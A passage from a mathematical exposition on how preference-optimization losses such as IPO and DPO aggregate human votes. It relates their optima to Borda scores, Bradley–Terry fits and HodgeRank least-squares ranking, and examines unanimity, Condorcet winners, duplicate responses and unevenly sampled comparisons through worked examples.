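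Even when the order is fixed, μ affects the size of the gaps. An opponent that two responses both beat nearly every time adds almost nothing to the gap between them. Take Bradley–Terry preferences with scores of 1, 0 and −5. With uniform μ, the IPO gap between the top two responses is 0.155/τ. If μ draws the three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the gap grows to 0.208/τ, a third larger. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ toward higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if their preference probabilities satisfy a certain condition. They show that the condition holds, for example, among a few reasonably well-separated good responses with a long tail of bad ones. Sampling from a strong model thus separates the good responses more clearly, but it also makes the trained model's output less varied.

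### Bradley–Terry gives the same order

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores r to the same data leads to a similar equation. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to r(k) is zero when

Σ μ(j) · σ(r(k) − r(j)) = B(k).

The left side is the fitted model's average probability that k wins, so the fit reproduces every response's weighted Borda score. For any number t, let f(t) = Σ μ(j) · σ(t − r(j)). This function increases with t and is the same for every response. Since B(k) = f(r(k)), a higher Borda score always means a higher r. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo, although the earlier versions assumed that the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model.

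IPO's equation takes the same form with a straight line in place of the S-shaped σ:

Σ μ(j) · (½ + τ(s(k) − s(j))) = B(k).

So in a tabular model with independent sampling, IPO and DPO rank the responses identically. They treat near-unanimous pairs differently, as the single-pair case showed, but this changes only the size of the gaps. In the worked example, the sizes nearly agree if DPO's τ is four times IPO's. DPO's gaps in IPO's units are then 0.26, 0.04 and 0.29, against IPO's 0.23, 0.03 and 0.27. The sizes differ more when agreement is stronger. If 90% prefer x to y, 90% prefer y to z and 98.8% prefer x to z, DPO's gaps are 86% larger than IPO's after the same adjustment.

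Ranking responses by Borda score can give a different order from ranking them by average log-odds, which DPO follows only when Bradley–Terry holds. In the four-response test by Azar and colleagues, raising the first response's probability of beating the second from 0.99 to 0.999 would give the first response the highest average log-odds. Its Borda score would be only 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the fourth response, so DPO's exact optimum would still rank the fourth first.

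The argument requires Bradley–Terry to have a finite fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that some datasets do not allow one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) states that a finite fit exists if every response beats every other at least once. IPO needs no such condition.

### What Borda scores measure

The best-known version of this result for language models is a theorem by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater is. They prove that with hidden context, unlimited data and uniformly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry learning orders responses by Borda count. They add a penalty on large scores to guarantee a finite solution. With non-uniform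 μ, the penalty would also need to be weighted by μ. An unweighted penalty would shrink the scores of rarely sampled responses more than the rest and could change the order.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) restates the theorem for leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes. The paper requires the same number of votes for each pair and warns that the result may fail otherwise. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the proof above works for any weights of the form μ(i)μ(j).

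Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda score with uniform μ as the response's average percentile, which is the percentile at which each rater would place the response among all the responses, averaged over raters. IPO's implicit score is therefore this average percentile divided by τ. It doesn't reflect how much a rater likes a response beyond where the rater places it.

A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upward, it is worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so its average worth is still a. The option 0.9 has a Borda score of 0.5, because half the raters place it at the 90th percentile and the other half at about the 10th. The option 0.4 has the same Borda score, although its average worth is less than half as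 much. The scores learned with the logistic loss closely followed the Borda scores and diverged from the average worth.

Whether average worth would be a better goal depends on the case. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot, most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, while a minority needs the information badly. Averaging percentiles favors the majority. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they prove that no method can always recover the order of average worth from pairwise comparisons alone.

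Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and mention the criticism that this rewards blandness. The percentile formula seems to support a weaker claim. A response that half the raters rank first and half rank last has the same Borda score as one that everybody ranks exactly in the middle. Borda favors the compromise only if its average percentile is higher, in which case the compromise can win even when a majority prefers the polarizing response.

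### Unanimous preferences

Suppose each voter has a complete ranking of the responses, and every voter ranks a above b. To compare the Borda scores of a and b, go through their possible opponents:

- Against a third response c, any voter who ranks b above c must also rank a above c. So P(a,c) is at least P(b,c).
- Against a, response a scores ½ by convention and b scores 0.
- Against b, response a scores 1 and b scores ½.

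The last two opponents each put a ahead by ½, and no other opponent puts it behind. So B(a) − B(b) is at least (μ(a) + μ(b))/2, and the gap is at least

(μ(a) + μ(b))/(2τ).

IPO therefore satisfies unanimity for every μ that gives all responses positive probability. Bradley–Terry produces the same order whenever its fit is finite, so it also satisfies unanimity in that case.

The exact difference in Borda scores is (μ(a) + μ(b))/2 plus the sum, over every other response c, of μ(c) times the share of voters who place c between a and b. If every voter ranks a and b next to each other, this sum is zero and the difference equals the lower bound.

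With 100 equally sampled responses and τ = 0.1, that bound guarantees a gap of only 0.1, which multiplies the odds of a over b by about 1.1 relative to the reference policy. With only two responses, the same unanimous preference and τ give a factor of about 148. If all voters rank a first and b last among the 100 responses, the factor is about 20,000.

Such a small gap can easily be missed in finite data. If a and b each win about half their comparisons, a Borda difference of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 comparisons per response, or a million labels in total. About 200 of those labels compare a directly with b, and a wins all of them. Anyone looking only at these direct comparisons would conclude that a beats b long before a million labels had been collected. But they make up only 1% of each response's comparisons, and the regression weights them the same as the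 rest.

The proof also assumes that each rater ranks the responses consistently. Suppose everyone prefers a to b and 90% prefer b to c, but only 20% prefer a to c. At least 70% of the raters must then have cyclic preferences, preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. If μ draws c 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the Borda score of a is 0.42 and that of b is 0.64. IPO therefore ranks b above a, even though every rater prefers a to b.

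### Changing and combining votes

The closed form is linear in the preference probabilities, which makes it easy to see what a change in the votes does. If the share preferring i to j rises by δ and nothing else changes, B(i) rises by δμ(j) and B(j) falls by δμ(i). The gap grows by

δ(μ(i) + μ(j))/τ.

Chen and colleagues call this pairwise monotonicity, meaning that stronger support for i over j never lowers the probability of i relative to j. As with a single pair, the effect does not depend on the starting level of support. The new factor μ(i) + μ(j) equals one with two responses but 0.02 with 100 equally sampled responses, so a change in any one vote matters much less when there are 100. The probabilities of the other responses relative to one another stay the same, though each response becomes slightly less likely relative to i and slightly more likely relative to j.

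The same theorem covers pooling raters and pooling sampling distributions. If training on two groups of raters separately, with the same μ, gives the same policy, then training on any mixture of the groups also gives that policy. Likewise, if two sampling distributions lead to the same policy for the same raters, so does any mixture of the distributions. The printed proof uses ratios of Borda scores, but identical policies imply only that the differences between scores are identical. Both results still follow directly from linearity.

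Linearity also gives a stronger result, closer to what one would want from an election. If two groups of raters each lead IPO to rank i above j, the combined group does too, even if the two trained policies otherwise differ. The same holds for mixtures of sampling distributions, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the mixture. But merging two finished datasets can reverse an order on which both agree, because no pair then contains one response from each source.

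### Duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in several wordings, so a list of candidate responses may contain near-copies. Suppose we add an exact copy of x to the list in the worked example and keep μ uniform over the list. The copy has the same preference probabilities as x, and therefore the same Borda score. But x and its copy now make up half of every response's opponents, whereas x alone made up a third.

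| Copies of x on the list | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.340 | 0.360 |

One extra copy of x ties y and z, and a second puts z ahead. Copying z instead would have widened y's lead. Copying a response under uniform sampling is equivalent to giving it more weight in μ, as Gölz and colleagues note in a similar setting.

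This equivalence also shows when duplicates are harmless. If a model gives an answer 40% of the time, the Borda scores are the same whether it always uses one wording or splits the 40% between two, provided that raters treat the wordings alike. Duplicates cause problems when someone samples uniformly from a list of the distinct wordings, because an answer's weight then depends on how many wordings it has.

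Duplicates can also affect the trained policy through the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform over the list, adding a second copy of x raises the total reference probability of x, in either wording, from a third to a half. At τ = 1, the trained policy's total probability of x then rises from 39% to 56%.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing response should leave the whole learned reward function unchanged. This is stricter than the usual requirement in voting theory, which concerns only the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a version for near-copies, which requires that a response and its near-copy receive almost the same score and that adding the near-copy hardly changes the scores of the existing responses. IPO satisfies the first condition for exact copies but violates the second, as does Bradley–Terry.

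Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for Bradley–Terry that replaces the sampling weights. They represent responses as points in a space and weight each by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split a single share. The closed form suggests that the same weights would work for IPO, because every Borda score stays the same if the copies of x together keep the weight that x had alone. Choosing the space and the measure of distance is difficult, since they determine which responses count as copies.

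## Missing and unevenly sampled comparisons: IPO as least-squares ranking

The Borda result requires every response to be compared with the same mix of other responses, and many datasets don't meet this condition. It fails if someone takes one response in each pair from a new model and the other from an old one, discards pairs that look too close, or merges data collected from different models. Each pair's share of the labels, w(i,j), can then be anything, including zero. IPO's loss is still a least-squares problem, but the solution is generally not a Borda score, and it can rank b above a even if everyone prefers a to b.

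### HodgeRank's problem and IPO's

Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye introduced HodgeRank in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* for data as incomplete as the Netflix film ratings, where 99% of the possible entries are missing. Each voter who compared i and j contributes a number for how strongly that voter prefers j to i. The average of these numbers is Ȳ(i,j), and w(i,j) counts the voters who compared the pair. HodgeRank then chooses scores s to

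minimize Σ w(i,j) · (s(j) − s(i) − Ȳ(i,j))²,

with one term for each compared pair.

The paper offers four ways to turn opinions into numbers. In the one it calls "binary comparison", a voter contributes +1 for preferring j and −1 for preferring i. Ȳ(i,j) is then the share who prefer j minus the share who prefer i, or 1 − 2P(i,j). The sign convention is the opposite of IPO's, since a positive entry at (i,j) favors j. Reversing the sign of everything inside the parentheses gives

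Σ w(i,j) · (s(i) − s(j) − (2P(i,j) − 1))².

IPO's target for the same pair is (P(i,j) − ½)/τ, which equals (2P(i,j) − 1)/(2τ). Dividing HodgeRank's scores by 2τ therefore gives IPO's implicit scores, up to a shared constant.

| HodgeRank, with the sign reversed | IPO |
|---|---|
| One voter's +1 or −1 | One label's target, +1/(2τ) or −1/(2τ) |
| Average margin, 2P(i,j) − 1 | Average target, (2P(i,j) − 1)/(2τ) |
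| Number of voters who compared the pair | Share of labels on the pair |
| Score difference, s(i) − s(j) | 2τ times the gap of i over j |

HodgeRank's scores correspond to implicit scores, so a perfect fit can leave the loser more probable than the winner if the reference policy favors the loser strongly enough. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also points this out.

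From here on, scores and gaps are in units of 1/(2τ), so a unanimous pair has a target of 1. Setting the derivative with respect to s(k) to zero gives one normal equation per response:

Σ w(k,j) · (s(k) − s(j)) = Σ w(k,j) · (2P(k,j) − 1),

where both sums run over k's opponents j. In the paper's notation, this is Δ₀s = −div Ȳ. Δ₀ is the graph Laplacian, now with arbitrary weights, and the divergence at k is the weighted sum of the entries Ȳ(k,j). The minus sign comes from the sign convention.

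### Correcting for the strength of opponents

Dividing the equation for k by the total weight of k's comparisons gives

s(k) = (2 × k's win rate − 1) + the average score of k's opponents.

A raw win rate measures the first term, which is almost all one needs under independent sampling. Gölz and colleagues bound how far a response's win rate (its wins divided by its comparisons) can differ from its weighted Borda score in a finite sample. With uneven weights, a response can have a high win rate because its opponents were weak, and the second term corrects for that. The opponents' scores depend on their own opponents, so all the equations have to be solved together.

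Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, works through an example with seven objects and seven comparisons. X1 beats X3, which beats X5. X2 beats X4, which beats X6. X5 beats X6 and X7, and X7 beats X6.

| Object | Wins and losses | Win rate | Least-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1–0 | 100% | 1.81 |
| X3 | 1–1 | 50% | 0.81 |
| X2 | 1–0 | 100% | 0.48 |
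| X5 | 2–1 | 67% | −0.19 |
| X4 | 1–1 | 50% | −0.52 |
| X7 | 1–1 | 50% | −0.86 |
| X6 | 0–3 | 0% | −1.52 |

X1 and X2 each won their only comparison, but X1 beat a much stronger opponent. X3 ranks above X2 despite winning only half its comparisons, because X3 lost only to X1 and X2 beat only X4.

Csató also shows how to reach these scores by iteration, starting with each object's wins minus losses, then adding the average for its opponents, then for its opponents' opponents, and so on. In this example the final order appears only after the thirteenth step, and Csató admits it is not clear why such long chains of comparisons should still matter. The worry is reasonable, because each comparison in a chain adds or subtracts a full unit, whether the win was narrow or decisive.

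### Complete and disconnected comparison graphs

If every pair has the same weight, the weights match those from sampling responses independently from a uniform μ, so least squares again ranks the responses by Borda score.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* is a recent example of HodgeRank used in this case. It compares 20 language models on mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions, with 80 attempts per question. Every pair of models has the same number of comparisons, and HodgeRank's order exactly matches the order by average accuracy on both the easier benchmark and the hardest one. The orders must match when margins are binary, because one model's margin over another is then the difference in their accuracies. The opponent correction matters more on platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare only some pairs of models and the pool of models keeps changing.

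At the other extreme, the comparison graph can be disconnected. Suppose raters compare short answers only with short answers and long ones only with long ones. Adding 10 to the score of every long answer leaves every score gap in the loss unchanged, so the data can't determine the gap between a short answer and a long one. Csató states that, for any comparison graph, the least-squares scores are unique up to a shared constant exactly when a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items.

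HodgeRank resolves the ambiguity by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared scores, which gives each disconnected group an average score of zero. For a tabular model, plain gradient descent from the reference policy ends with the same score gaps. The short and long answers then have equal average implicit scores, even if every rater would prefer every long answer to every short one. This tie comes from the starting point, since no label compares a short answer with a long one.

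### A unanimous preference that IPO reverses

Even a connected graph can give a bad ranking. Suppose a single voter ranks four responses a, b, c, d, in that order. The data contain four of the six pairs, with weight 1 on ad, bc and cd and weight ε on ab. All four labels agree with the voter's ranking, so all four targets are 1.

There are two sources of evidence about the gap g of a over b. The direct comparison puts a ahead by 1. The indirect route goes through the other three pairs: a is 1 above d, c is 1 above d and b is 1 above c, which puts a 1 *below* b. If g differs from −1 by some amount x, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly over the three pairs, at a cost of 3 · (x/3)² = x²/3. The indirect route therefore counts as a single comparison of weight 1/3, and the best g minimizes

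ε(g − 1)² + (g + 1)²/3.

The solution is

g = (ε − 1/3)/(ε + 1/3) = −1 + 6ε/(1 + 3ε).

| Weight ε of the pair ab | Gap of a over b |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.54 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.1, b leads c by 0.85, c leads d by 0.85, and a leads d by 1.15. IPO therefore ranks them b, a, c, d, although the only voter prefers a to b and said so in a direct comparison.

The pair ab has to make up more than 10% of the labels to prevent this. In a dataset of 3,100 labels, with 1,000 on each of the three heavy pairs and 100 on ab, b still wins even if all 100 direct comparisons favor a. Adding more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help, nor would changing τ, which only rescales the gaps.

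When ε = 0, putting b first is a sensible guess, because nobody has compared a with b, and b beat something that beat d, while a has only beaten d. But b stays first even when there is direct evidence that a beats b. The label "a beats d" is true of any gap above zero, but the squared loss sets a target gap of exactly 1 and penalizes anything larger. The correct order, with gaps of 1 between neighbors, would put a at 3 above d, which overshoots that target by 2.

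The proof that IPO respects unanimity under independent sampling relied on a and b being compared with the same responses. Here a is mostly compared with d, and b with c. The proof can fail even when every pair is sampled. If ac and bd also have weight 0.1, and the voter again prefers the higher-ranked response in each, b still leads a by 0.37.

With these labels, the logistic loss has no such conflict. Scores of 3t, 2t, t and 0 order every pair correctly, and the loss falls toward zero as t grows. Unless a scores above b, that pair alone contributes at least ε · log 2 to the loss, so any scores with a total loss below this amount must rank a above b.

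But this protection depends on letting the gaps grow without limit, which IPO was designed to prevent. With 10% label smoothing, the logistic loss has a finite optimum, where a scores about 0.47/τ below b at ε = 0.1. Even without smoothing, gradient descent from equal scores puts b ahead for a while before it reaches the correct order. Early stopping, which helps keep DPO from degenerating in practice, could therefore leave b ahead.

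### Why the loss no longer maximizes the win rate

In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues point out that the match between IPO's original objective and the squared loss follows from IPO's definition of reward and doesn't generally hold for other rewards. That reward is a win rate against one fixed distribution of opponents. With arbitrary weights, response k is compared with opponent j in proportion to w(k,j), so each response has its own distribution of opponents, and the opponents' average score no longer cancels out of the gaps.

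In the four-response example, the fitted policy doesn't maximize the regularized win rate against any opponent distribution μ that covers all the responses. For a voter with a consistent ranking, a has a higher weighted Borda score than b under every such μ, so the optimum of the original objective has a positive gap of a over b, whereas the fitted gap is negative.

The loss in performance can be large. With a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the fitted policy produces b 92% of the time and a 6% of the time. It wins 64% of comparisons against opponents drawn uniformly from the four responses. The true optimum for those opponents produces a 92% of the time and wins 85%, with about the same KL divergence from the reference policy (1.08).

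### Linear margins and log-odds

Another of HodgeRank's four margins is the log-odds of the preference probability. The statistics literature calls this choice the Bradley–Terry model and calls binary comparison the linear model. If Bradley–Terry holds, log-odds margins add up exactly along every chain of comparisons. Least squares on log-odds and the logistic loss then both recover the true scores on any connected graph, whatever the weights.

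Linear margins don't add up in this way, so for IPO the weights matter even when Bradley–Terry holds. Suppose a, b, c and d have Bradley–Terry scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0, so that about 95% of people prefer each response to the next. With the weights of the four-response example and ε = 0.1, IPO's gap of a over b is −0.41, so IPO ranks b above a. The uneven weights cause this error, because IPO orders responses correctly for Bradley–Terry preferences under independent sampling.

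Log-odds margins are infinite for unanimous pairs. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) uses a version of HodgeRank that sets these infinite margins to zero and then drops every pair whose margin is zero. Taken literally, this discards exact ties as well as unanimous pairs, and it would discard all of the single voter's data. The paper's formula also fits s(j) − s(i) to the log-odds in favor of i, so better items get lower scores, and ranking the best items first means sorting scores in ascending order. On the Netflix ratings, HodgeRank's inventors found that log-odds gave poor results and left them out of their comparison.

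*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) lists several margins between the two, including Mosteller's angular transform, which replaces 2P − 1 with its arcsine. This stays finite at unanimity, and its sampling variance is roughly the same at every level of agreement, unlike that of IPO's labels. It wouldn't correct the order in the four-response example, because any bounded margin gives all four unanimous pairs the same finite target, and rescaling that target leaves the order unchanged.

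### Origins and axioms

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) traces least-squares ranking to Thurstone in 1927 and Horst in 1932, when psychologists wanted to place stimuli on a scale using judgments about pairs. According to Csató, Horst and Mosteller (1951) treated the case where every pair has a comparison, and Gulliksen (1956) and Kaiser and Serlin (1978) extended the method to missing pairs.

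Swiss-system chess tournaments have the same problem, because players meet only some of the others and their schedules differ in difficulty. Recursive Buchholz, a rating method for such tournaments, repeatedly adjusts each player's results for the strength of the opponents. Csató notes that it gives exactly half the least-squares rating, and so the same ranking. HodgeRank later added a way to split the residual, the part of the data that no scores can fit, into local and global cycles.

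Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, survey more than forty results from social choice theory on which properties single out methods of this kind. One of them, by Barzilai and Golany, shows that with complete comparisons, a method must give Borda scores if it treats all items alike, is additive and recovers the scores whenever the margins are exact score differences.

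Chebotarev and Shamis also prove that a method is self-consistent exactly when its scores solve a system of equations built from a monotone function. Self-consistency requires i to score above j whenever i's results are at least as good and its opponents are stronger, or its results are better and its opponents are no weaker. Their theorem assumes complete comparisons, but the least-squares equation has the right form on incomplete data too. Each response's score is the average of its opponent's score plus its margin over that opponent, so if two responses have the same number of comparisons, the one with better results against higher-scoring opponents scores higher.

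Self-consistency doesn't prevent the reversal of unanimity, and at ε = 0 it even requires it. There, a and b have one win each, but b's opponent c scores higher than a's opponent d, so b must score higher than a. The axiom gives more credit for wins against stronger opponents, and it doesn't require the ranking to follow a unanimous direct comparison.

A rival axiom, independence of irrelevant matches, requires the order of two items not to depend on a comparison between two others. Least squares violates it. If a ties with c and b ties with d, least squares ranks a above b when c beats d, and below b when d beats c. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* proves that no ranking method can satisfy both this axiom and self-consistency on incomplete data. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) argues against requiring independence when comparisons are missing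 or repeated. This seems right, since the result between c and d carries information about how strong the opponents of a and b were. When every pair is compared exactly once, the conflict disappears, and least squares gives the same ranking as counting wins minus losses.

Generalized row sum is a compromise between the two. It solves

(I + λL)x = (1 + λmn)r,

where L is the graph Laplacian, r is each item's wins minus losses, m is the largest number of comparisons for any pair and n is the number of items. At λ = 0 it ranks by wins minus losses, and as λ grows it approaches least squares. *From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* shows that it satisfies a version of self-consistency for incomplete data.

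In the four-response example with ε = 0.1, generalized row sum ranks a above b only when λ is below 1/7. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* suggests setting λ to 1/(m(n − 2)), the largest value considered reasonable in that literature. In this example that value is 1/2, so b still ranks above a.

### Reweighting pairs and other remedies

If every pair has some labels, the most direct remedy is to multiply the loss on each pair by μ(i)μ(j)/w(i,j) for any chosen μ. This restores the weights of independent sampling, and with them the Borda scores, the win-rate objective and unanimity for voters with consistent rankings. HodgeRank likewise doesn't require the weight to be the number of voters. The drawback is noise, since a few labels on a rarely compared pair may count as much as thousands on another.

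Reweighting can't create labels for missing pairs, so giving the observed pairs equal weight doesn't always restore the correct order. It does in the four-response example, where raising ab to weight 1 puts a ahead by 0.5. But suppose there are four separate copies of the indirect route, each with its own c and d, so that there are ten responses and 13 observed pairs. Every pair has weight 1 and every label agrees with the voter. The four routes have a combined weight of 4/3, more than the direct comparison's 1, so b beats a by 1/7.

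Reweighting also cannot repair unrepresentative labels. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues study data in which the choice of pair depends on where the items stand in a rater's own ranking. In one of their examples, 80% of people rank item 1 first, and everyone else ranks it last. If each person reveals only how their second and third choices compare, item 1 is compared only by people who rank it last, so it loses every time. The observed probability that item 1 is preferred is 0, the true probability is 0.8, and no weight on the pair changes the observed value.

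However, they found that when full rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, this kind of selection distorts the size of each majority but never its direction. In their simulations, replacing counts with relative frequencies to stop frequently observed pairs from dominating did not improve Bradley–Terry fitting. They also took one comparison from each of 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi. For the same number of comparisons, comparing the items at two randomly chosen positions gave better estimates than always using the same two positions.

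If labels are still to be collected, one can choose which pairs to label. Xu and colleagues choose each new pair to strengthen the weakest connection in the comparison graph, which they measure by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Their rule doesn't need the labels. In the four-response example, before anyone has compared a with b, it selects that pair because a and b sit at opposite ends of the chain. But they aim to reduce the effect of random noise on the scores, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the scores preserve unanimous preferences.

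One could also penalize a label only when the winner leads by less than the target. For a single contested pair, this one-sided squared loss has the same optimum as IPO, 2P − 1. For the single voter, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give zero loss, and any scores that fail to put a above b give a loss of at least ε. But the one-sided loss sets no upper limit on the gap for a unanimous pair, and it loses the exact match with Borda scores under independent sampling.

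## A majority favorite that IPO ranks second

Under independent sampling, IPO respects unanimous preferences among voters with consistent rankings, but it can still overrule a majority. In the voting example, three of the five raters rank the responses a, b, c, and the other two rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each rival by 60% to 40%, and the majority order is a, b, c, but IPO with uniform sampling ranks b first.

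### The fit, pair by pair

The Borda scores are 0.567 for a, 0.633 for b and 0.300 for c. The difference between b and a, divided by τ = 0.1, is 0.67. If the reference policy is uniform, the trained model is therefore about 1.95 times (e^0.67) as likely to produce b as a. It produces b 64.6% of the time, a 33.1% and c 2.3%. Raising τ to 1 reduces the ratio to 1.07 but keeps the order. DPO also ranks b first, since these preferences have a finite Bradley–Terry fit.

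| Pair | Share preferring the first | Target at τ = 0.1 | Fitted gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.6 | 1 | −0.67 | −1.67 |
| a over c | 0.6 | 1 | 2.67 | +1.67 |
| b over c | 1.0 | 5 | 3.33 | −1.67 |

IPO's ranking of a and b combines their direct comparison with an indirect one through c. The direct comparison puts a ahead of b by 1. In the indirect comparison, a is 1 above c and b is 5 above c, so a is 4 below b. The indirect comparison gets half the weight because it uses two pairs instead of one, and the weighted average of 1 and −4 is −0.67. The margin of b's unanimous win over c is five times that of a's win over b, which is large enough to put b ahead even at half weight.

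The Borda scores lead to the same result. Against a and against b, response a does better than b by 0.1 each time. Against c it does worse by 0.4, because it wins only 60% of those comparisons and b wins all of them. In general,

B(a) − B(b) = 0.1 · (μ(a) + μ(b)) − 0.4 · μ(c) = 0.1 − 0.5 · μ(c).

So a comes first exactly when c makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, regardless of how the rest divides between a and b. More generally, if a share p of the voters rank a, b, c and everyone else ranks b, c, a, then a comes first exactly when 2p − 1 is greater than μ(c). Under uniform sampling, a needs more than two-thirds of the voters. If c were half the sample, a would need more than three-quarters.

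### What the choice of μ can repair

Chen and colleagues turn this dependence on μ into a set of general results. Their Proposition 4 states that no fixed μ makes IPO put the Condorcet winner first for all preferences. The proof takes any μ over three responses and builds preferences to defeat it. Response 1 beats each of the others with probability ½ + μ(3)/4, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 1 − μ(3)/4 (after simplification). The matrix is valid, and it gives

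B(2) − B(1) = μ(3) · (μ(1) + μ(2))/4,

which is always positive. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner, but IPO ranks response 2 above it.

The example above with two groups of voters extends to any number of responses. Let c stand for all the responses other than a and b. If p is above one half and 2p − 1 is less than the combined weight of the responses in c, then a is the Condorcet winner but b has the higher score.

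Proposition 4 allows the preferences to depend on μ, whereas Theorem 5 allows μ to depend on the preferences. For any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ then ranks that winner first. The proof uses a μ that samples the winner almost every time. Against the winner, every other response scores less than ½, while the winner scores ½ by convention. Adding a small amount of uniform sampling keeps all the responses in the data without changing which one ranks first.

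The theorem also covers the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. Some μ gives every member a higher score than every response outside the set. Two inequalities in the printed proof point the wrong way, but the argument works once they are reversed.

Choosing such a μ is difficult because it requires knowing which response wins. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first and leave the procedure to future work. They also argue that a suitable μ can arise naturally, because people and well-trained models tend to produce better responses more often. That helps in the five-voter case only if the model produces c less than 20% of the time. The argument is weaker when a model often gives mediocre answers.

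Getting the whole order right is harder than getting the winner right. The first half of Proposition 6 gives preferences under which the Condorcet winner among K responses can rank anywhere from first to second-last, depending on μ. Response 1 narrowly beats every other response, while every other response almost always beats those after it. If nearly all opponents drawn from μ are response j, then responses 2 to j − 1 rank above response 1. Response 1 cannot come last, because a Condorcet winner has a weighted Borda score above the average of ½.

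The second half states that for some preferences with a consistent majority order, no μ recovers that order. The four-response matrix printed in the proof does not show this. The proof's first inequality requires 7/8 of people to prefer response 2 to response 4, and with that value, sampling the four responses 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of the time gives the correct order. The claim itself is true, and 16 voters are enough to prove it:

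| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |

The majority order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Response 1 beats the others by 10–6, 12–4 and 10–6, response 2 beats responses 3 and 4 by 14–2 and 12–4, and response 3 beats response 4 by 9–7. The score differences are

B(1) − B(2) = (μ(1) + μ(2) − μ(3) − μ(4))/8,

B(3) − B(4) = (μ(3) + μ(4) − 2μ(1) − 2μ(2))/16.

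IPO ranks response 1 above response 2 only if the two together make up more than half the sample. It ranks response 3 above response 4 only if responses 1 and 2 together make up less than a third of the sample, so no μ produces both rankings.

Under strong transitivity, IPO keeps the majority order for every μ (Theorem 8), so none of this can happen. Without it, some μ reverses a pair. The five voters' preferences violate strong transitivity because a beats c by a smaller margin than b does.

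### The case for a

The Condorcet argument is that if the model answers b, three of the five voters would vote to replace it with a, whereas no answer could win a vote to replace a. The argument also holds that c should not affect the result, since no voter prefers it to b. Without c on the list, IPO would put a first by 60% to 40%. With c on the list, the order of a and b depends on how often c happened to be sampled, so whoever assembles the comparisons can choose the winner without changing any votes. The argument is strongest when the list of candidates is arbitrary.

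### The case for b

Replacing a with b gives three voters their second choice instead of their first, and two voters their first choice instead of their last. The three voters lose one place each and the two gain two places each, so b leads the Borda count by one point. The two voters gain two places each only because they rank c between b and a. That ranking is some evidence of how strongly they prefer b to a if c is a typical response, but not if c is on the list by accident.

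Borda also has an axiomatic defense. Young proved in 1974 that four axioms single out the Borda winner, and Nitzan and Rubinstein extended the result to the whole ranking in 1981. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, state the axioms as follows:

- Neutrality: renaming the responses only renames them in the result.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each rank a at least as high as b, so does the combined group, and strictly higher if either group does.
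- Faithfulness: with a single voter, the result is that voter's ranking.
- Cancellation: if every pair is tied, all the responses tie.

Consistency is the axiom that conflicts with majority rule. Suppose six voters join the five. Two rank a, c, b, two rank c, b, a, and two rank b, a, c. Among these six, each response is first, second and last equally often, and any rule that treats all voters equally and all responses equally must leave the three tied. Consistency then requires that adding these voters not change the order of a and b. But among all 11 voters, b beats a by 6–5 and c by 7–4, so the Condorcet winner changes from a to b. Therefore, no rule that treats all voters equally and all responses equally can satisfy consistency and always rank the Condorcet winner first.

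A defender of majority rule can reply that the six voters are not neutral between a and b, since four of them prefer b. The disagreement is over whether the rule should ignore that majority, as consistency requires, and the axioms don't settle it.

Some majority rules keep a form of consistency. The survey by Chebotarev and Shamis lists a theorem by Young and Levenglick that derives the Kemeny rule from neutrality, a majority condition on neighboring responses, and a weaker version of consistency that applies to whole rankings. For the six added voters, Kemeny's best rankings are the three they submitted. None of these is a, b, c, so the two groups share no best ranking and the weaker consistency condition does not apply.

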